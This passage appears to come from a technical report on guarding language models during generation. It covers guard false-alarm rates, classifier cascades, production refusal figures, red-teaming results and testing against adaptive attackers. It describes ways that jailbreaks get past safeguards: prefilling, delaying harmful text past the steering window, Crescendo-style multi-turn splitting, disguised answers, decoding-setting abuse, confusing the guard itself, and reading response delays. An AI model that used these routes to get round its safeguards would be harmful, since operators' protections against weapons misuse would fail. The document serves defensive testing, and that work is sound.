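The formula overstates the false-alarm rate because the checks aren't independent in practice. Two checks a token apart cover almost the same text, so they tend to make the same mistake. The long runs of high scores from PGuard's running-average version are a sign of this. If all 500 checks were always right or wrong together, the false-alarm rate for the whole answer would be 0.01%, the same as for a single check. The true rate lies between that and 5%.

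Mistakes also cluster by subject. Suppose that 1% of harmless answers concern poisons or explosives, that each check on those answers has a 1% false-alarm rate, and that the guard never errs on the rest. The average rate per check is still 0.01%. Over 500 checks, the guard would stop 99% of the answers on those subjects, or about 1% of all harmless answers instead of 5%. A toxicology student would still find the service almost unusable.

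Reducing the number of checks helps less in this case. With 25 checks, the guard would stop 22% of the answers on those subjects, or 0.22% of all answers. With 500 checks, it would stop between four and five times as many, whereas the formula for independent checks gives about twenty times as many.

Since nobody knows the correlation in advance, an operator should measure false alarms per answer. To do this, the operator runs the guard over complete harmless answers exactly as it will run in service, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of answers exceeds it. This takes a lot of data. Even with 10,000 harmless answers, if ten exceed the threshold, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

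The answers should come from the service's own users where possible, because the rate varies greatly with the traffic. On Qwen3.5-9B, PGuard's recurrent version flagged 0.24% of answers in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and 4.69% in WildChat. Lin and colleagues treat both datasets as harmless, but some of WildChat's real conversations are harmful, so some of the flags there may be correct.

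Checking the prompt as well adds refusals. The same version flagged 7.04% of WildChat prompts, so an operator who blocked every exchange that either check flagged would refuse between 7.04% and 11.73% of these exchanges, depending on how much the flags overlap.

### Two-stage cascades

Anthropic and OpenAI use a two-stage cascade, in which a light check runs on every exchange and a heavier one runs only on suspicious exchanges. If the light check takes a fraction c of the compute of the heavy one, and a share e of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average compute per exchange is c + e times that of the heavy check.

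Anthropic's first cascade used a classifier about a third the size of the main one and passed on about 10% of traffic. It should therefore use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that total, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Their other figures suggest a smaller saving. The newer main classifier alone used a third as much compute as the earlier exchange classifier, and the whole cascade used 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. This puts the cascade at 3/5.4 = 0.56 of the newer classifier's compute, so the real system used some compute that the simple sum leaves out.

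The lighter stage used most of the compute, so the next step was to reduce what it used. Replacing it with a probe brings c close to zero. In Anthropic's later system, the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the full check, so the system should use about 0.055 times the compute of running the full check on everything. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

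The reported 100-fold saving over running the classifier on everything comes from a test set of exchanges about weapons. On real traffic, 5.5% is passed on to the classifier, so the saving can be at most 18-fold.

A cascade can reduce wrongful refusals as well as overhead, because a flag from the first stage no longer blocks an answer by itself. In the PGuard tests on Alpaca, the probe flagged 0.215% of answers. An external guard reviewed only those and confirmed about a quarter, which left 0.056% blocked. The first stage can therefore use a low threshold and tolerate many false alarms, as long as the second stage can handle the volume.

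The saving depends on how much traffic goes on to the second stage, and Alpaca is an easy case. PGuard's versions on smaller models flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of WildChat answers, more than 20 times the share on Alpaca. Escalation would also rise during a wave of attacks, when delays matter most. The operator has to decide beforehand whether the system will hold text back until it is checked or show it unchecked when the second-stage classifier falls behind.

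### Overhead and refusals in production

Anthropic has published the clearest figures from real use. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that their input and output classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a system that had a refusal rate of 0.05% and used about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier.

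The table compares four systems from the 2026 paper. Costs are relative to the older design with separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

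The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% of queries makes progress look greater than it was, because Anthropic's 2026 version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The newest system refuses about a third fewer queries than that version, and slightly more than the two systems in between. Its main advantage is a 40-fold saving in compute, though part of that saving comes from the newer main classifier and faster software, which would have helped without a probe or a cascade.

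A relative cost of 3.5 means 3.5% of the older design's cost, not 3.5% of the model's. If the older design still added about 23.7% to the cost of the model, the newest one would add roughly 0.8%. This is only a rough estimate, because both the classifiers and the models they protect changed between the two papers.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with ten million queries a day would refuse 5,000 of them. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, there would be 100 such attempts a day, and even if the system caught them all, 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. If mistakes were independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a conversation would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one refusal. But mistakes cluster by subject, so most people would never see one, and a few researchers in chemistry or biology would see them often.

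## Testing the defence against attackers who adapt to it

An attack success rate (ASR) describes how a defence handled the attacks that somebody ran against it. Real attackers change their approach after each refusal, so an operator also needs to know how well the defence holds up against people who study it. A thorough test has five stages:

1. Write down what the attacker controls and knows.
2. Run a fixed set of known attacks with the defence on and off.
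3. Give skilled attackers access to the defended system and let them adapt.
4. Test the whole serving system, including the software around the models.
5. Keep monitoring once the system is in use.

### What the attacker controls and knows

The test plan should specify which attackers the operator wants to stop, because they differ in what they can control. People who use a chat website can write prompts and read the answers. Developers who call the model from their own software may also be able to change the sampling settings, edit earlier turns of the conversation or supply the first words of the answer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the defence, so no check of this kind protects against them.

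The test should also state what the attackers know. Researchers have published most of these methods, so it is safest to assume that attackers understand how the defence works, even if they can't see its settings. Some will have a copy of the guard. Anyone can download Qwen3Guard, for example, and test prompts against it without the operator seeing the failed attempts.

Xu and colleagues suggest choosing SafeDecoding's strength and the number of steered tokens at random, so that attackers can't tune a prompt to fixed values. This helps less when attackers can retry. Suppose an attack works under one in five of the possible settings. If each try gets a new random setting, at least one of ten tries will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

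The plan therefore needs to say how many tries the attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, this was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would have a 59% chance of breaking the chemical safeguards. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but still likely to be well above 5.7%. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

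The plan also has to define what counts as a breach. If a single answer can do harm, one success is enough. Anthropic's researchers focus instead on universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most dangerous questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to build a weapon would need detailed, reliable help with many separate steps and couldn't spot the model's mistakes. By this standard, an attack that gets answers to one question in ten is a much smaller problem than one that gets answers to nine.

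### What a fixed set of attacks can show

A fixed test set contains attack prompts prepared in advance, usually by attacking a model without the defence. Testers can replay these prompts easily and repeatedly to find installation errors and to check whether an update has weakened the defence.

The test set should include plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks, because a model that refuses the plain requests can still comply with the jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, scores models' safety on both and calls the difference the resilience gap. All 39 models it tested scored lower on the jailbreaks.

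The tests of SafeDecoding appear to have used only fixed attacks. Xu and colleagues don't describe any of their six attacks as adapted to the defence, and their results suggest that they replayed the same prompts against every defence. With a rival defence that filters out improbably worded prompts, Vicuna's scores on five of the six attacks exactly match its undefended scores, including an average harm rating of 4.66 for PAIR. PAIR rewrites a prompt in response to the model's answers, so a fresh search against each defence would almost certainly have produced different scores.

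The evidence for SSD and SafeSpec has a similar gap. SSD's tests used prefilling attacks and older methods such as GCG and PAIR. The older methods can adapt a little if their search runs against the defended model, but they weren't designed to keep SSD's match ratio high. None of the seven attacks on SafeSpec was designed to evade its safety head. The published ASRs show that these defences stop attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but not how much harder an attacker who knows about the match ratio or the safety head would have to work.

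A result on a fixed set of prompts is best read as the minimum an attacker can achieve, because the attacker can use the best prompt in the set and may find a better one.

The nonprofit FAR.AI has measured how much expert guidance improves jailbreak attacks. In July 2026 it combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them all against four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that expert guidance found another 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. If each attack counts once, 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared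 with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%.

The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With no successes in 1,500 attempts, the true success rate is probably below 0.2%, but that estimate applies only to attacks assembled in the same way. FAR.AI calls the test "a floor, not a ceiling". Someone did find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

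These results are for complete products, so they don't show how much of the protection came from the model's training and how much from checks during generation. An operator can find out by running the same attacks with each check switched off in turn.

### How the judge changes the result

A person or program has to judge whether each answer was harmful, and the choice of judge can change the ASR more than the defence does. Jiang, Li and colleagues observe in *SceneJailEval* that the usual methods classify answers only as harmful or not.

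The judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases. In the SafeDecoding tests against undefended Vicuna, the attack success rate measured this way was 100% for DeepInception and 40% for Template, but GPT-4's harm ratings for the two attacks were nearly equal, at 3.62 and 3.63 out of 5.

The phrase list can also make a defence appear to cause harm. One rival method splits a prompt's words into unusual tokens, which can confuse the model. With this method, DeepInception's ASR against Llama-2 rose from 10% to 40%, while the average harm rating fell from 1.18 to 1.16. Most of the extra "successes" were probably confused or irrelevant answers that contained no apology.

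A language model that reads the whole answer avoids these mistakes, but its verdicts depend on its instructions and the cut-off the tester chooses. If one team counts ratings of 4 and above as successful attacks and another counts only 5, they can report different ASRs for identical answers.

Anthropic grades answers with rubrics when the amount of detail matters. An unguarded model answers each question, and a language model turns that answer into a checklist of technical points. Another model counts how many of these points the attacker's answer contains. In the first round of tests, an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. In a published example, an answer scored 6 out of 12. If the unguarded model had scored 10, this answer would pass at a threshold of one half but fail at three-quarters.

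A rubric that lists expected points can give credit to an answer whose steps don't work together, and it can miss a correct method that the unguarded model didn't mention. Specialists should therefore read the answers that score close to the threshold.

Judge errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the true ASR is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of harmful answers but also marks 2% of harmless ones as harmful. The measured ASR is 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. If a tester knows the judge's detection rate s and false-alarm rate f, the true rate is approximately

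(measured rate − f) / (s − f).

To estimate s and f, people have to label a few hundred answers by hand. At very low rates, it is simpler to read every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures. They should judge only the text that reached the user, including any harmful text sent before the guard stopped the answer.

### What happened when people attacked Anthropic's classifiers

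In red-teaming, people try to break a system on its owner's behalf. Anthropic invited 405 participants to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants could see whether the system blocked an attempt and then try something else, which tests adaptation much better than replaying stored prompts.

Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours trying in total, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. Some participants extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, nobody got more than six answers.

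The human red-teaming and the low refusal rate are evidence about different versions of the system. Human red-teamers attacked an earlier version, which refused far more harmless requests than later ones. The newer classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and the researchers tested them automatically. With these classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them.

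Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar tests on four successive designs, with eight questions each. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
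| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The rate falls from the first design to the last, but the counts are small. Suppose the first two systems were equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of their 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability that two or fewer did is

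0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

A difference at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore appear by chance about one time in four. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.15 for the difference between the final system and the first. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a probability of about 0.045. But this grouping is easy to choose after seeing the results, and the calculation assumes that each vulnerability was discovered independently.

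The conditions also changed between rounds. The systems protected different Claude models. From the third design onwards, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, gave participants the old questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks easier to find. But Anthropic also stopped charging participants for queries, which may have encouraged careless queries and lowered the rate per query.

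The severity of the attacks suggests that the newer designs are stronger. Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. It took 30 hours to find and didn't produce answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

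Better attackers may still break a defence that withstands a bounty programme. No participant in the programme got all eight answers in full detail from the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with "substantial effort and automated tools". Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote about the cascade. They report no comparable attack on the final system, which may be stronger or may not have faced the same effort.

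An operator with a smaller budget can do the same on a smaller scale. A few skilled people with access to the defended system and to earlier failures will teach the team more than thousands of stored prompts. The team should record how many hours and queries each attacker used, including those who failed, and report how often attacks succeed at several levels of effort. It should also keep some attackers' prompts out of the guard's training data, so that it can test the next version on attacks the guard wasn't trained on.

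### Steering that stops and models that fail together

Red-teamers can save time by first testing where a defence is likely to be weak. Defences that steer only the start of an answer can fail once the steering ends, so an attacker can get around them by delaying the harmful part. For example, some of SafeDecoding's answers begin with a refusal and then comply, and it also fails against prefilling attacks.

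A probe or streaming guard that reads the entire answer is a better remedy than longer steering. Testers should include answers that turn harmful early, halfway through and near the end, and report the detection rate for each group, because a single average could hide a complete failure in long answers.

Defences that compare two models have a different weakness: they work only when the models disagree. Wang and colleagues plotted SSD's average match ratios and found a clear difference between mathematics problems and harmful requests at the start of an answer. However, an average doesn't show how many attacks look like ordinary requests. If neither model recognises a disguised request as harmful, nearly all the draft tokens match and SSD doesn't detect the danger. Testers should therefore check the match ratio for every successful jailbreak, not just the average.

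The same problem limits the benefit of stacking defences. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same attack only 1% of the time. In general, if they miss shares a and b of the attacks and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that gets past both is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, both miss the same attack 1% of the time when their misses are independent and 5.5% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 1, the second check catches nothing that the first one missed.

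Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a text classifier benefits from a lower correlation between the two, but Cunningham and colleagues measured that correlation on stored attacks. An attacker who can try again will look for prompts that fool both checks, and low correlation on old attacks doesn't guarantee that such prompts are rare.

The most useful figure for an operator is the share of attacks that every layer missed, measured on attacks that red-teamers developed against the complete stack. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates will usually underestimate this share. Training the layers on different data, or building them from different model families, should make them less likely to miss the same attacks.

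### Disguised answers and long conversations

Anthropic responded to disguised answers with the exchange classifier, which reads them together with the prompt. Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker because they lower its accuracy. For example, Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Guessing scores about 25% because each question has four options, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

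That loss of ability offers some protection, but relying on it is unwise because other disguises may reduce the model's ability less. Neither attack used a disguise that can only be understood with the prompt, so the figures may not apply to that kind. As models improve, half of their ability may also become enough to help with a dangerous task. A test of disguised output should therefore measure both how often the guard misses the answer and how useful the answer would be once decoded.

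An attacker can also spread the harm over a long text or many turns of a conversation. Reconstruction attacks scatter fragments through one text. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes Crescendo, in which a series of innocent questions gradually leads a model towards restricted content. Microsoft, whose researchers identified the technique, said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

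A guard that reads each answer separately has little chance against an attacker who splits a harmful request across turns, so it should read the whole conversation. The team therefore needs to test it at different conversation lengths. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes and classifiers on stored attacks, they cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens. An operator whose model accepts a million tokens can't assume that those results hold beyond that length. The team should place the same harmful request near the beginning, middle and end of long documents, and also divide it between turns. Only monitoring by account is likely to help against people who start a new conversation for each fragment.

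### Control over settings and attacks on the guard

A defence that works with greedy decoding may fail when callers can choose other decoding settings. SafeDecoding's ASR, for example, is slightly higher under nucleus sampling. Attack research has found that changing decoding settings can be enough to jailbreak many open models. Kadadekar found no detectable safety change at temperature zero, but this is not evidence that safety is unchanged at other settings.

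When sampling is random, an attacker can also succeed by repeating a request. If a harmful answer has a 2% chance of appearing each time, 50 identical requests produce at least one 64% of the time. The operator can restrict the settings callers may use, prevent them from supplying the start of an answer, and limit repeated requests. Every combination of settings that remains available needs testing, especially the highest temperature with the widest choice of tokens. If callers can supply the start of an answer, the guard has to read that text too.

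Attackers can also target the guard. Many guards are language models, so text written to confuse a language model may confuse them too. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions. He was speaking about models in general, but a guard could make the same mistake. Red-teamers should attack the guard directly as well as the target model, and check that instructions inside the conversation can't change the guard's verdict.

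Attackers can improve faster if the guard gives them feedback, so an operator shouldn't return risk scores or explain which part of a prompt caused a refusal. Response times can also give feedback. SafeSpec is less than half as fast on jailbreaks as on harmless requests, so a slow answer suggests that the safety head has reacted. An attacker could change a prompt until the delay disappears. Releasing text at a steady pace would hide part of this signal. Research cited by Kadadekar also shows that the timing of speculative decoding can reveal information about users' prompts.

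An attacker may want to slow the server down. With 20 candidates per rollback, the average jailbreak prompt makes SafeSpec write about 76 extra steps. Xu and colleagues regard this slowdown as proof that SafeSpec is working as designed, which is reasonable when attacks are rare. Rate limits for each account are the obvious defence. A load test should also include a flood of jailbreak prompts, to see whether the system starts letting answers through unchecked.

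### Testing the whole serving system

Even a perfect classifier is no use if the server keeps sending tokens after a flag. This happened in Anthropic's first round of red-teaming, when a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through. That is nearly 100 words of English, enough for a list of ingredients or several steps of a procedure. An attacker who could get the model to continue from each interruption would need only about eight requests to collect 1,000 tokens. Testing the classifier alone could not have found this error, because the classifier flagged everything correctly.

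Cunningham and colleagues list reliable infrastructure among the main lessons of their later work, and report that software bugs can act as effective jailbreaks. They recommend end-to-end testing and checking that different implementations behave the same way. One safe method is to make the guard flag a harmless phrase that never occurs in normal use. Testers then request that phrase through every route available to users, including the website, phone app and API, and count the tokens that arrive after it.

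The team should repeat this check under less comfortable conditions:

- The guard is slow, or doesn't respond at all.
- The user reconnects or asks the model to continue after a stop.
- The server is processing as many requests as it can handle.
- Someone has updated the target model, the draft model or the rule for accepting drafted tokens.

For each case, the team should confirm that the server does what the operator intended, whether that is holding the answer, stopping it or sending it unchecked. The team should also check that, after a rollback, the deleted text is gone from the user's screen, the conversation history and the model's stored context, or it may influence the next attempt.

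A jailbreak can do more harm when the model is an agent, which uses software tools to act for a user, because nobody can undo an action such as sending an email. Kumari notes that the damage from a jailbreak depends on what the model can access. She also reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that read a model's internal signals and can block its use of tools. A test for an agent should confirm that a flag stops the next action as well as the text, and that the agent can access only the data and tools it needs.

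### Monitoring after release

Testing has to continue after launch because attackers keep working. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to fit their defence to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red-teaming. An operator should also repeat the fixed attacks after every change to the models or the server.

Missed attacks are hard to find in ordinary traffic because they are rare. If one exchange in 100,000 contains an attack that got through, a random sample of 10,000 exchanges will probably contain none. Reviewers will find more by reading exchanges that scored just below the guard's threshold or came from accounts with many flags. They still need a small random sample to find attacks that got low scores.

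Someone testing the guard's limits quickly accumulates flags. When counting red-teaming queries, Cunningham and colleagues included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. The final system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, a hundredth of that threshold. A high refusal rate is therefore a useful reason to look at an account, but a chemistry teacher could have one too. A person should read some of the conversations before the operator restricts anyone.

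When reviewers find a successful attack, the team should save it, test close variations and work out which layer should have caught it. The team can then retrain or adjust that layer and measure refusals of harmless requests again, because a quick repair could stop one jailbreak by blocking an entire subject.

### Rating the jailbreaks that get through

An ASR doesn't help a team much in deciding which of many reported jailbreaks to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks. It covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks, and it resembles CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. The Forum's earlier *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards its members were using or studying and the known limits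 of each.

Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | Model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
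| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment to find | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. For example, a widely known prompt that helps someone flood a website with traffic may be easy to use, but it adds little because criminals already sell that service cheaply. A jailbreak that removes all of a model's safeguards is serious even if experts took weeks to find it.

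The baseline for capability gain rises as other models and tools improve. The same jailbreak could score 2 one year and 0 two years later, without any change to the model or its defence. Teams should record the date of each rating and the tools they used as the baseline. A jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, but teams should handle it through ordinary policies and security ratings.

Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity framework when it made Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that one led to the other. The Forum invited comments on its version until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then.

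For defences that work during generation, the ratings measure how serious a successful attack is, which the ASR does not. A defence that stops 99% of attempts might still have one failure that anyone can look up and use on any target, while a defence that lets through 5% might allow only narrow attacks that are no more useful than a web search. Neither the ASR nor the rating measures how hard it would be to find the next jailbreak, so red-teaming reports should include the hours and queries spent on attacks that failed.
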